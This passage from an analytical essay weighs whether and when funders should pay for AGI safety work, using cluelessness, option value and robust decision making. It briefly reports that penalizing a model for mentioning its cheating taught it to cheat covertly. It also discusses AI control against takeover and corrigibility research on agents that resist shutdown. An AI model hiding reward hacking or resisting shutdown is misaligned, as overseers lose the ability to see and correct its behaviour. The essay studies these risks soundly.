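Bouchard's fourth premise is that a measure built on the wrong theory may make things worse. Such a claim can mean that nothing rules out the harm, that there is some evidence for it, or that nobody can tell whether the measure would do good or harm overall. A bare possibility of harm is a poor reason to reject a grant, because every option carries one, as Manson's catastrophe principle showed. If there is evidence of harm, a funder can weigh it against the benefits. But if nobody can tell whether the overall effect is good or bad, weighing may be impossible, which is a serious problem for precaution.

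### The murderous AGI

Bouchard suggested that an alignment technique could make a benevolent AGI murderous, but he gave no mechanism and followed the suggestion with "Who knows?" For this to happen, builders would have to apply a technique meant for one kind of machine to a different kind that was safe without it, and then not notice the result until it was too late. Many techniques for language models couldn't even run on a brain emulation.

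Two examples from training language models come closest to showing how a precaution might do harm. In 2019, OpenAI researchers were training a model to write text that people rated highly. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, and while the researchers slept, the model learned to write sexually explicit text, which raters had been told to rate very low. In 2025, OpenAI reported that penalizing a model for mentioning its cheating in its written reasoning could teach it to keep cheating without mentioning it.

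So an alignment technique can make a model worse, or make its bad behaviour harder to see. But in both cases the technique went wrong on the kind of system it was meant for, and the researchers discovered this by looking at the results. Neither case suggests that such a technique would make a safe machine of another design murderous.

Harm is more likely to come from people's trust in the technique. A company might rely on a safeguard developed for an older design and release a new system that it would otherwise have held back. This could cause a disaster even if the safeguard had no effect on the system itself.

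### Ways of backfiring that have evidence behind them

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. In Nielsen's view, the main danger of superintelligent AI is the power it would give people, including the power to make dangerous technologies more easily, and alignment doesn't remove that danger.

The standard example is training from human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method, and its success drew heavy investment into larger models. How far this brought AGI forward is much less clear. Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers,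 has argued that the effect was small because companies would soon have found another way to make their models useful.

Grants can also strengthen the companies a funder is worried about. In 2017 Open Philanthropy agreed to give $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit little more than a year old, and gained a seat on its board. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm two years later and is now one of the leading commercial developers. It already had wealthy backers, so it might well have grown without the grant, and the board seat may have done some good. But some donors worried about AI have since paid for campaigns to pause its development, and it is hard to see how both kinds of grant could have been good for the world.

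A pause would do harm more directly, by delaying whatever AI would do for medicine and the economy. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, each year of delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it caused.

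That calculation assumes the pause delays AGI. If current methods never lead to AGI, a pause on large models prevents no catastrophe of this kind, and people still lose the benefits of ordinary AI. This case is the best support for premise 4, since the pause does net harm because it relies on the wrong theory. But the harm is far smaller than extinction, so a funder could accept a considerable chance of it.

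### Two tests for a feared effect

Hansson, who described the dying lake, has proposed two tests for arguments from mere possibility. The first is whether the opposite effect is as well supported as the feared one. The second is whether some different effect is as well supported and favours the opposite decision.

Suppose a funder is considering a grant to improve training from human feedback, and a critic objects that the technique might make a benevolent AGI murderous. The opposite possibility, that it might make a murderous AGI benevolent, has at least as much support, since the technique already makes current models behave better in many ways. The objection therefore fails the test of opposite effects, and the funder can set it aside.

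A critic who says that the grant will speed up capabilities has a better case. The grant could have the opposite effect if it drew researchers away from capabilities work, or if they found a danger that delayed a release. But the history of human feedback gives more support to the speed-up, so this objection passes. Under the test of rival effects, the funder then considers the benefit it hoped for, that better training may correct a system's goals before its release. Evidence supports this benefit too, and it favours making the grant. The funder now has a supported reason on each side and has to compare the sizes of the two effects, which the tests can't do.

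### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers call the inability to judge an action's overall consequences *cluelessness*. James Lenman raised the problem in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the theory that an act is right if it has the best consequences. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose descendant, many generations later, is Adolf Hitler. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out the general argument. Many important actions affect which people will exist, and many trivial ones help cause those actions. Foreseeable consequences are therefore a tiny part of the total.

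Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that an action's unforeseen effects almost certainly don't cancel out. If an action has a million independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1, the total will typically be about 800 away from zero. That could easily outweigh the good of helping somebody across a road. Greaves therefore accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one action will turn out better than another.

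But *expected* effects can cancel even when actual effects don't. For every story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. If we give each story a credence of one in a billion, the risk of a dictator doesn't affect the difference in expected value between helping and not helping. Greaves calls such cases *simple*, and thinks we can ignore their unforeseeable effects.

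This relies on giving two possibilities equal credence when the evidence favours neither, and Lenman objected that such reasoning is unsound. It can give contradictory answers when people divide the possibilities differently, as it did for the funder's theories. Greaves accepts this, but thinks a restricted version must be right for stories that match so exactly, even though nobody has yet said what the restriction should be. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

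In a *complex* case, there are real reasons to think the unforeseen effects favour one action, different reasons to think they favour the other, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving money for bed nets that protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and the effects of that on everyone else may well be larger than the benefit to the children. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments rest on different evidence, so they don't cancel out as the two stories about the dictator do.

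The murderous AGI is a simple case, and the effect of safety research on capabilities is a complex one. The reasons to expect safety research to speed up capabilities concern investment and competition, while the reasons to expect it to make systems safer concern how training shapes goals. Nobody has a common scale for weighing these reasons against each other.

Greaves tentatively suggests that a person in a complex case should have a set of credences, some favouring one action and some the other. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen drew out a consequence for choosing between charities. According to a *Summary* of the paper, the Against Malaria Foundation saves a child's life for roughly every $5,000 it receives, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant one sick child's wish. Maximality rejects an option only if another beats it at every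 credence in the set. Under this rule, if some reasonable credences make the long-run effects of saving lives bad enough to put Make-A-Wish ahead, someone who wants to do the most good has no grounds to prefer the malaria charity, even though it seems the obvious choice.

Some readers will take this as a reason to reject maximality. Mogensen argues that the usual ranking of the two charities conflicts with a set of assumptions that each seem plausible, so anyone who keeps the ranking has to give up one of them.

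### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, extended the problem in a series of forum posts in 2025. His argument is about *impartial* altruism, which counts the effects of an action on everyone, however distant in space or time. In *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026), a summary that happens to share its title with Greaves's paper, he gives three premises:

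1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to think that an idealized version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would find its expected value higher.
2. If a person's understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason, and the actions are incomparable.
3. People's understanding of the total consequences of any action is that coarse, largely because they have never thought of many of the possibilities.

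It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. Incomparable actions are different from equally good ones. If two grants were equally good, adding a dollar of benefit to one would make it better than the other, but incomparable grants stay incomparable after a small improvement to either.

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) applies this to AI control, the study of safeguards that would limit the damage an AI could do even if it had bad aims. He supposes that work on control would change the chance of AI permanently taking power from people by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The work could increase the chance by making companies complacent or speeding up capabilities research. If a takeover counts as −100 and nothing else matters, the work is worth between −1 and +2, so it could be good or bad. DiGiovanni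 says he made up the figures, and that their arbitrariness is the point, because nobody has reason to prefer narrower ones.

The calculation assumes that a takeover would be bad. DiGiovanni doubts even this on a cosmic scale, because it is unclear whether human or AI colonization of space would be better for everyone it affected, perhaps including alien civilizations. He therefore argues that a measure must aim at an outcome that is better (*outcome robustness*) and make that outcome more likely without side effects that outweigh the gain (*implementation robustness*).

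Past reversals support the third premise. For instance, early warnings about the dangers of AGI looked plainly good, but they may have helped inspire people to found companies that now build it. People have found several considerations of this kind, so there are probably more. DiGiovanni adds that the ideas people think of are a biased sample, because their interests, friends and the fashions of their community affect what occurs to them.

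### Replies to DiGiovanni

The simplest reply, which the philosopher William MacAskill and others have made, is that unknown good and bad effects cancel in expectation because nobody knows which way they lean. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new effect should change what people expect of those still undiscovered, so good and bad would no longer cancel. This is only partly convincing, because someone about to see how a coin landed can still think heads and tails equally likely. But the coin's matching sides are a reason to think so, and the ideas people happen to have had about AI give no similar reason to expect the good and bad effects they have missed to balance.

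Richard Ngo objected that people also face unawareness in everyday decisions, yet aren't clueless about them. DiGiovanni agrees about everyday decisions, and thinks people can trust their judgement when they understand the mechanisms involved or have often succeeded in similar cases. Neither condition holds when people judge effects on the whole future.

The forum's August 2026 competition for critiques of the argument drew 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the winning essays did not significantly change the judges' minds. DiGiovanni and Mogensen were two of the three judges, so the verdict is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

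Elliott Thornley won first prize for disputing the inference from incomparable pairs of actions to the conclusion that no preference is ever justified. Maximality can keep an action that isn't best at any credence in the set, like the sure 2.35 in the earlier coin example, even though a random choice among the others does better. Thornley concludes that some preferences are justified. The third judge, Jesse Clifton, liked the argument but thought that being best at one credence is very weak support for an action. A job at a relatively responsible AI company might be best at one credence and terrible at another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause.

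Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* questions whether maximality is the right rule at all. Under it, a single dissenting credence can turn a clear preference into none. Vinding prefers to ask *how strongly* the range favours an action, and gives one possible measure, without firmly endorsing it:

strength = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B)

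In DiGiovanni's example, work on control has a range of −1 to 2, with a midpoint of 0.5 and a half-width of 1.5. If doing nothing counts as exactly 0, the strength is 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.33 in favour of the work. But if the lower end of the range were −3, the strength would be −0.5 / 2.5 = −0.2, in favour of doing nothing. Clifton has a similar main worry, which is that the edges of such ranges are hopelessly fuzzy. Vinding's approach is still an improvement for a funder who can roughly justify the edges, because it uses more of what the funder knows.

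*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. A person may have all the relevant facts without having worked out what follows from them, and West argues that they can estimate and limit how much they are missing. This works best for oversights that more thought would correct, and helps less with a new AI design that depends on experiments nobody has done.

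Another prize essay defends *bracketing*, basing a decision on the effects one isn't clueless about. In the version it favours, which considers people individually, if an action is better for someone and its effects on everyone else are unclear, the decision should rest on that person's interests. DiGiovanni found this more plausible after reading the essay, but doubts that it will guide action much, because most choices seem good for some far-future people and bad for others.

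Most funders can make a grant without settling this dispute, because they aren't responsible for the whole universe. A government that wants to keep its citizens alive for the next thirty years can treat a catastrophe that would kill them as bad without considering alien civilizations. Most of DiGiovanni's worry about outcomes then disappears, but the worry about implementation remains, because the government still has to judge whether a measure makes the catastrophe less likely. To judge this, it can compare a fairly short list of known mechanisms, such as faster capabilities research and misplaced trust, and allow some margin for any it has missed.

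A funder who accepts the argument in full also has no impartial case for basic science, because the long-run effects of a discovery about the brain are at least as hard to judge as those of a safety grant.

### Small and reversible measures

Trying a measure on a small scale can help even when nobody knows whether it will do good. Suppose a measure would be worth either +10 or −10 at full scale, and the funder can say only that the credence in +10 is between 0.2 and 0.8. The expected value of full adoption is then anywhere from −6 to +6. Now suppose the funder can first run a trial at one hundredth of the scale, learn from it whether the measure works, and expand only if it does. With a credence of p in success, the expected value is

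10p − 0.1(1 − p)

which is 1.92 when p is 0.2 and 7.98 when p is 0.8. The trial beats doing nothing at every credence in the range, and would do so for any p above about 0.01. Even maximality therefore favours the trial over doing nothing.

The example assumes that the trial reveals whether the measure works. A company can try a new rule for reporting accidents and see within a year whether people follow it. But if a training method teaches a model to hide its cheating, a trial of that method will look like a success. Some effects may also appear only in systems much more capable than today's, so a small trial on current models would not reveal them.

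It also assumes that the harm stays in proportion to the trial and ends when the trial does. This is often untrue of research, because a discovery that costs little can spread everywhere, and nobody can withdraw it. Ending a grant doesn't undo its effects either. Open Philanthropy could stop funding OpenAI, but it could not turn the company back into a small non-profit.

A government can lift a pause on AI development, but it can't undo the deaths of people who needed a treatment the pause delayed. Chip makers might also keep improving their products during the pause, so that AI progress jumps when it ends. An expiry date would limit the deaths but do little to prevent the jump.

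Starting with small trials can do harm if AGI arrives suddenly. In Bouchard's Scenario A, which has a hard takeoff, a funder still running trials when the takeoff begins has no time to expand the measures that worked. Small trials are therefore more useful for measures that people can test now and expand quickly than for those that take many years to build up.

### Doing nothing

A funder might respond by keeping the money. Greaves observes that many people refrain from giving large sums to charity because they want more confidence that giving does good, even though they don't believe it does harm. But keeping the money doesn't avoid the problem here, just as it didn't under the catastrophe principle. AI companies carry on without the research or rules the money would have paid for, and if the overall effect of a safety grant is undetermined, so is the effect of withholding it.

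Bouchard reasonably demands an argument that a measure won't backfire, but this demand can't favour inaction unless those who recommend inaction accept the same burden. They would have to argue that leaving AI development to the companies and governments now in charge of it won't end badly, and under premise 2 they don't have the probabilities they would need.

Many people think it is morally worse to cause a harm than to fail to prevent one. DiGiovanni's argument does not challenge such principles, because it concerns only impartial consequences. A funder who holds this view could require stronger evidence for a grant that might speed up a dangerous technology than for giving nothing. This view counts against funding basic research into intelligence, because that research also helps make AGI possible. It counts much less against funding emergency planning, which gives nobody a new way to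 build a dangerous machine.

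## Acting now or waiting for better science

A funder who keeps the money this year can still spend it later, perhaps to better effect. Bouchard's fifth premise is that funders lose little by waiting, because work done after people understand how to build AGI will be worth far more than work done now.

### The case for waiting

Bouchard supports the premise with two examples. In one, humanoid robots grow from 0% of the economy in 2025 to 1% in 2030, 25% in 2040 and 50% in 2050. Bouchard imagines that six months of studying the problem at 1% would be worth much more than five years at 0%. Once robots reached 1%, people could look at real ones and find out who makes them, what they cost and whom they obey.

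The other example is someone who wonders whether new synthetic drugs, chemically unlike any known molecule, would make people cleverer or more confused, kinder or more suspicious. Nobody can yet make, simulate or test the molecules. Bouchard thinks that even 1,000 years of thought would teach this person next to nothing, and that a year of experiments would be worth more than a century of thinking.

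*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, by Toby Ord, made a more qualified version of this argument in 2014. Ord wrote that people see the near future more clearly than the distant future. Somebody might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, and then learn that another danger mattered more or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done decades early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. But early work that changes a movement's direction or brings in more people might be worth ten times as much as the same work done later. He also noted that some research has to be done in stages, so hiring more people can't always make up for a late start.

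Bouchard's examples show that evidence makes research more productive, which is hard to dispute. But in each example, people also have plenty of time to use the evidence. Robots take ten years to go from 1% of the economy to 25%, so six months of study still leaves most of that time to act. Nothing terrible happens during the year of drug experiments. The examples don't cover a danger that arrives within months of the first good evidence.

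Thinking without experiments can be more useful than it is in the drug example. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption in common use, although nobody had built one. Cryptographers designed replacements, and the American standards agency published the first of them in 2024, before such a machine existed. This worked because theorists already had an exact account of what a quantum computer could do, whatever it was made of. David Deutsch, the physicist whose point about prediction Bouchard borrows, had supplied much of that account in 1985. Nobody has an equally exact account of AGI, so safety researchers can't expect the same success.

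### Byrnes's reply

In the discussion under Bouchard's October post, Byrnes considered the rule that people should start preparing when the time left before AGI equals the time needed to prepare. He called it a terrible model, because nobody will know either figure until it is too late, and there is already plenty of useful work to do. He thinks people should have been doing more of that work in 1995.

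Bouchard pointed out that LeCun himself expected his design to take "at least a decade and probably much more". Byrnes answered that the time left to prepare should be counted from the day LeCun's system does something impressive enough to make a sceptic feel that preparation is urgent, and he guessed that zero to two years would then remain. Researchers can also be too pessimistic about their own projects, and Byrnes gave the example of Wilbur Wright, who once expected powered flight to take fifty years and flew two years later. Bouchard replied that the post was only about whether AGI would arrive by 2032, and that someone could accept its conclusion and still want to prepare fifty or a hundred years ahead.

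*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the fuller argument for a short interval. Byrnes expects AGI to come from a learning algorithm like the one in the human cortex. He thinks this algorithm is fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome and people have used the same brain design for farming, science and space travel. Language models become useful early because they imitate what people have written. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, so it would look unimpressive for a long time. Once it could do intellectual work that language models can't, most of the difficult research would be over.

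Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Raising such a program to skilled human level takes a lot of work, but raising it far above that takes very little. He guesses that 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive brain-like system from superintelligence. He reads the scenario *AI 2027* as implying that language models would need millions of person-years to cross the same gap.

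The main objection, which Byrnes associates with Paul Christiano, is that when a technology could make people very rich, somebody usually builds a mediocre version first. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in such cases, but offers a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He thinks a simple idea can be very hard to find. He expects language models to help only a little, as research tools similar to search engines. If they are much better than that, they may help someone find the brain-like algorithm sooner, but they could also speed up the safety work that has to follow.

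Byrnes's range of zero to two years is one researcher's guess, and it depends on a theory of the cortex that nobody has demonstrated. The comparison with AlphaZero also favors a short estimate, because a computer can play millions of games against itself and each game has a clear result. Still, Byrnes has described a mechanism, and nothing in established science rules it out, so a short interval is a realistic possibility in the sense that defenders of precaution use.

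If current methods lead to AGI instead, the interval is already longer than two years, since GPT-3 impressed people in 2020. On this theory, the technology has begun to spread and researchers can experiment on it, which is when Bouchard says study becomes worthwhile. The fifth premise therefore supports waiting only if AGI will come from designs that don't yet work.

### The value of keeping an option open

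Economists have a precise account of when it is better to wait. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and the French economist Claude Henry studied decisions that people can't undo.

Suppose a government can clear a forest for farms worth 100. The forest is worth either 160 or 20, with equal chances, and scientists will know which in ten years. Keeping it permanently has an expected value of 90, so a government that has to make a final decision now should clear it. But a government that waits can keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 160 and clear it otherwise. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 100 = 130, minus whatever ten years of crops would have earned. Waiting is better unless those crops are worth more than 30.

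The gain of 30 is the *option value*, or quasi-option value:

option value = expected value of the best choice after learning − value of the best choice now

The value of learning more before deciding can't be negative, because people can always ignore what they learn and do what they would have done anyway. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) showed that this is the same quantity as the value of a company's option to postpone building a factory. Postponing has value only because the company learns something in the meantime and can still build.

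The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide for governments, includes the same condition, that people gain nothing by delay if nothing can resolve their ignorance. Bouchard calls the uncertainty about the robots of 2050 irreducible. If so, a funder who waits learns nothing until the robots appear, and waiting then helps only if the robots spread slowly.

In the forest example, people can't undo the results of acting. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) examines the reverse case, in which they can't undo the results of not acting. Sewage flows into a lake, and past some unknown point the trout die out. Cleaning the water later may not bring them back, because another species has taken their place. A town that builds a treatment plant can switch it off if it learns that the lake was never close to that point, but a town that waits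 may lose the trout for good. In this case, the prospect of learning more favours early action.

Preparing for AGI is more like the lake example than the forest example. A grant can't be unspent, but a catastrophe would be irreversible in a much larger way. Building AGI is the closest equivalent to clearing the forest. Option value therefore gives the builders a good reason to wait, but gives a funder a much weaker reason to delay preparing for AGI.

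Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whatever people decide. But much of the information about AGI will arrive only if somebody runs an experiment, and some of it only if somebody builds a more dangerous system. A funder who waits for evidence about safety may therefore be waiting for research that nobody is paying for.

Even when harm builds up gradually, the prospect of better science can be a reason either to act now or to wait. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models a substance that may prove toxic, where the damage depends on how much people consume over two periods and scientists report on its toxicity in between. People can wait for the report before deciding whether to cut back, which favours consuming more now. But their later consumption, and so their exposure,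 will depend on the report, and cautious people may want to cut back early to protect themselves against that extra risk.

Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitude to risk. In a standard version of the model, γ measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value to someone as they get richer. Expecting better science justifies more prevention now only if γ is below 1, which means that each doubling of wealth is worth more to a person than the one before. Many economists estimate that γ is above 1, so this model often supports waiting. However, it assumes that the report always comes in time to act on, which Byrnes disputes.

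### An illustration: six months of work and an uncertain deadline

Suppose the essential safety work takes six months once people can see how AGI will work, and AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the two years after that point. If a funder waits until that point to start, there is a one in four chance that AGI will arrive before the work is finished.

Now suppose the funder also pays for early work, which has a chance q of carrying over to the design that succeeds, regardless of how long the window is. If it carries over, the safety work is ready even when the window is short, so early work adds 0.25q to the chance of being ready. If q is 0.3, that chance rises by 7.5 percentage points, from 75% to 82.5%.

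These numbers are invented, so each row below changes one assumption to show how the answer depends on it. The value of q is 0.3 unless a row lists another.

| Assumption changed | Waiting fails | Early work adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 7.5 points |
| The window can be up to five years long | 10% | 3 points |
| The later work takes a year | 50% | 15 points |
| People need three months to notice that the window has opened | 37.5% | about 11 points |
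| q is only 0.1 when the window is short | 25% | 2.5 points |
| There is an 80% chance of ample time in any case | 5% | 1.5 points |

The fifth row deserves particular attention because a very short window probably means that the winning design surprised people, and early work is less likely to suit a surprising design. A funder should therefore ask how often early work would carry over in the sudden cases, since how often it carries over in the other cases doesn't affect this calculation.

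Early work can also use up money that the later work needs. If this makes the later work fail one time in five even when there is enough time, the chance of being ready falls to 72%, and waiting is better. If the later work fails only one time in ten, the chance is about 77%, and early work is still worthwhile. With q at 0.3, the two policies break even when the later work fails about one time in seven. Any harm from early work, such as speeding up capabilities, also counts against it.

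Bouchard would presumably say that q is close to zero, in which case early work adds almost nothing in any row. Past safety research offers some evidence about whether q is that low.

### Which early safety work carried over

Learning from human preferences, the basis of training from human feedback, is the clearest success. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. A neural network learned to predict the answers, and the agent trained on its predictions. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which would have been hard to specify in code. They also tested the method on Atari games. They released their paper on the same day in June that Google researchers released theirs on the transformer, which today's language models are built on, so they can't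 have designed the method for those models, but within five years OpenAI was using it to train them.

The method carried over because it requires only that people can compare two of the system's outputs and that the system can learn from a reward. The fact that it carried over doesn't prove that it made the world safer.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, partly carried over from image networks to language models. Chris Olah and colleagues began with networks that classify images, and by 2020 they had found units that respond to curves and traced how the network combines simple detectors into more complex ones. One of their main tools was generating the image that activates a unit most strongly. This works much less well for text, because words can't be changed in tiny steps as pixels can. But researchers applied the general approach to language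 models and found the same problem they had met in image networks, that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Much of the later work on language models tries to solve that problem.

Formal work on idealised agents has carried over least to language models. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues asked how to build an agent that lets people switch it off. One proposal was to adjust the agent's utility function so that it would gain nothing by causing or preventing shutdown. They found that such an agent would also have no reason to keep its off switch working, and none of their proposals met all their requirements. The proposal doesn't apply directly to a language model, which has no explicit utility function to adjust. The question is still relevant, and testers now check whether language models resist shutdown. The mathematics might be useful for a planner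 like LeCun's, which has explicit objectives.

Bouchard's own example of misdirected early work is MIRI. She wrote that MIRI and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky expected symbolic AI to lead to AGI until 2016, though she wasn't sure of the date. Their writings don't support this. In 2007 Yudkowsky criticized programs that supposedly represent happiness by storing a statement that happiness is a state of mind. In *Logical or Connectionist AI?* (2008), he rejected the idea that researchers had to choose between logic and neural networks. MIRI's 2014 research agenda covered idealized agents without committing to a design, and a second agenda in 2016 covered systems built by machine learning.

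The complaint is partly true, though. MIRI underestimated neural networks, although it did not bet on symbolic AI. In its early years the institute hoped to write an AGI itself, in code that its programmers would understand, and much of its later research relied on formal logic. Yudkowsky said in 2023 that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected this technology to become.

Early theorists also missed facts that turned out to matter a great deal for safety. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord says earlier thinkers would have found it miraculous that AI systems reason in human language, which lets researchers read much of their thinking. Nobody could have planned to use this advantage before it appeared.

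These cases are too few to give a precise value of q, and they leave out many early proposals that people have forgotten. They do show that q isn't zero, and that it depends on how much the work relies on assumptions about the machine. The two lines of research that carried over best both began and ended with neural networks. A value of 0.3 may be fair for work on a design similar to the one that produces the first AGI, but it would be optimistic for work on language models if the first AGI is a brain emulation.

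### Whether basic science is neutral

Bouchard wants funders to pay for basic science while they wait. In the illustration, that does harm if the science brings AGI closer without lengthening the window. If a discovery about learning in the cortex made AGI arrive five years sooner but left the window unchanged, safety researchers would lose five years of early work and gain no extra time at the end.

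Byrnes thinks this is a real danger. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and he hopes nobody finds the right one until there is a much better plan for making brain-like AGI safe. He thinks AGI will come from researchers who test new ideas on toy models and publish them freely, much as basic scientists do. Once somebody understood the brain's method in outline, 100,000 existing neuroscience papers would help engineers fill in the details. He also says that many people doing this kind of research sincerely describe it in terms that suggest safety, such as "robustness" or "controllability".

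Byrnes studies the brain himself, so he doesn't oppose all such research. His work on the origins of human social instincts might help people give a brain-like AGI good motives without showing them how to make it intelligent. Research on why people care about each other, or on how to tell what a system is aiming at, is safer to fund than research on how the cortex learns so quickly, even though all of it is basic science.

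If Byrnes is wrong about the cortex, studying it is less dangerous, but researchers also learn less about how AGI will work. So the research that would make Bouchard's advice useful carries the kind of risk she asks others to rule out.

### Planning for both early and late arrival

In 2014, Ord was writing about a danger that he thought was probably 25 to 35 years away. He returned to the question of timing in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), where his median date for transformative AI is 2038, 12 years away, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. He defines transformative AI roughly as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the speed of scientific progress. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, which is at least 200 times Bouchard's estimate for AGI within seven, though the definitions differ.

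Ord argues that people can't wait for this uncertainty to go away, because it will probably last until the events arrive, when only crude responses will be possible. A minister who hears "we don't know" can't just pick a convenient date either. Ord compares the minister to the mayor of a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, though these will take years and will help only if the eruption comes late.

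The chance that transformative AI comes first reduces the value of a five-year project less than people tend to assume. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book needs about five years to have much effect. But if that chance is one in five, the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He told Wiblin that even a loss of half would be acceptable if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quicker one. This reasoning relies on a rough probability, which Bouchard's second premise rules out, but the probability could be far off without changing the decision.

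Ord thinks the early arrival of AGI deserves somewhat more effort than its probability alone would suggest, because people would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments neglect this case, while people who already work on AI safety may be neglecting late arrival. If AGI arrives late, the leading companies, governments and technology will probably be different, so work for that case should depend less on the details of current ones. Ord thinks different people can prepare for different dates. Someone with a good chance to improve safety at a company this year should take it, and someone who could build a new research field over ten years should do that, as long as funders make sure both groups have support.

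## Measures that hold under many theories

In October 2025 Bouchard asked whether anyone could strongly defend a course of action without knowing which theory of AGI is true or assigning probabilities to the theories. The best answer is to fund *robust* measures, which do acceptably well under most of the theories a funder considers, though they may not be the best choice under any of them.

Aiming for robustness is less cautious than using maximin, which led the funder in the earlier table of grants to give up on AGI. A robust measure can fail completely in a few cases and still be worth funding.

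Choosing a robust measure also differs from diversifying. A farmer who doesn't know whether the summer will be wet or dry can diversify by planting rice in one field and millet in another, and will probably lose one of the crops. The robust choice is a crop that grows tolerably in either kind of summer. A funder who divides the budget among safety projects for six AGI designs is diversifying. Most of those projects will not matter, and perhaps none will matter if the first AGI has a different design.

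### How Robust Decision Making works

Analysts who use Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method that Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed at RAND, start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, rather than choosing a plan to suit a forecast, as analysts usually do.

In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe how they tested a southern California water agency's plan. The plan was to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but it did not account for climate change. They ran it through a computer model in 200 cases, each with different assumptions about the climate, the economy and the agency's ability to carry out the plan. They counted a case as a failure if the total cost was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate, and about 120 of the 200 cases failed.

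They then looked for what the failures had in common. Of six uncertain factors, three mattered, and only in combination: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, noticeably less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. They revised the plan so that the agency would compare projected supply with demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap passed a set size. That gap is a *signpost*, an observable sign that it is time to change the plan. These changes cut the failures from about 120 to about 30 without changing what the agency did at the start. The agency also chose to recycle more water and to store more from wet years, which brought the failures down to 25. Further improvements would have removed almost all of them, but would have been harder to carry out.

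A second case bears directly on Bouchard's first premise. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. The outcome depended on 17 uncertain factors, which could combine in far too many ways for anyone to consider individually. Lempert and colleagues ran thousands of these combinations and found that the decision depended mainly on the chance of a very large attack and on how much Congress would pay the uninsured. The guarantee saved money under almost any assumption about Congress other than the agencies'.

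Nobody has a computer model of AGI comparable to a model of a water system, so a funder has to work through the cases by hand. The eight classes described earlier differ in how much computing power the first AGI needs, how suddenly it arrives and whether people can read its aims. Suppose a government plans to register large data centres and have inspectors spend months studying the aims of each new system trained there. The plan works only in the one class of the eight where the AGI needs a large data centre, arrives gradually and has aims that people can read.

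If the inspectors also test what systems do, they no longer depend on reading the systems' aims, and the plan works in two classes. A duty to report incidents would alert them to systems trained elsewhere, so the plan would work in four. An emergency plan for shutting down data centres would let the government respond if AGI arrived suddenly in one of them, bringing the total to six. The government would still have no way to respond to an AGI that arrives suddenly and needs little computing power. A signpost for that danger would be a small, cheap system that does what only the largest systems could do before.

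The example is optimistic, because it assumes that each measure works wherever it applies. But it shows how a funder can improve a plan without choosing between LeCun's and Hawkins's theories.

### Choosing what is good enough

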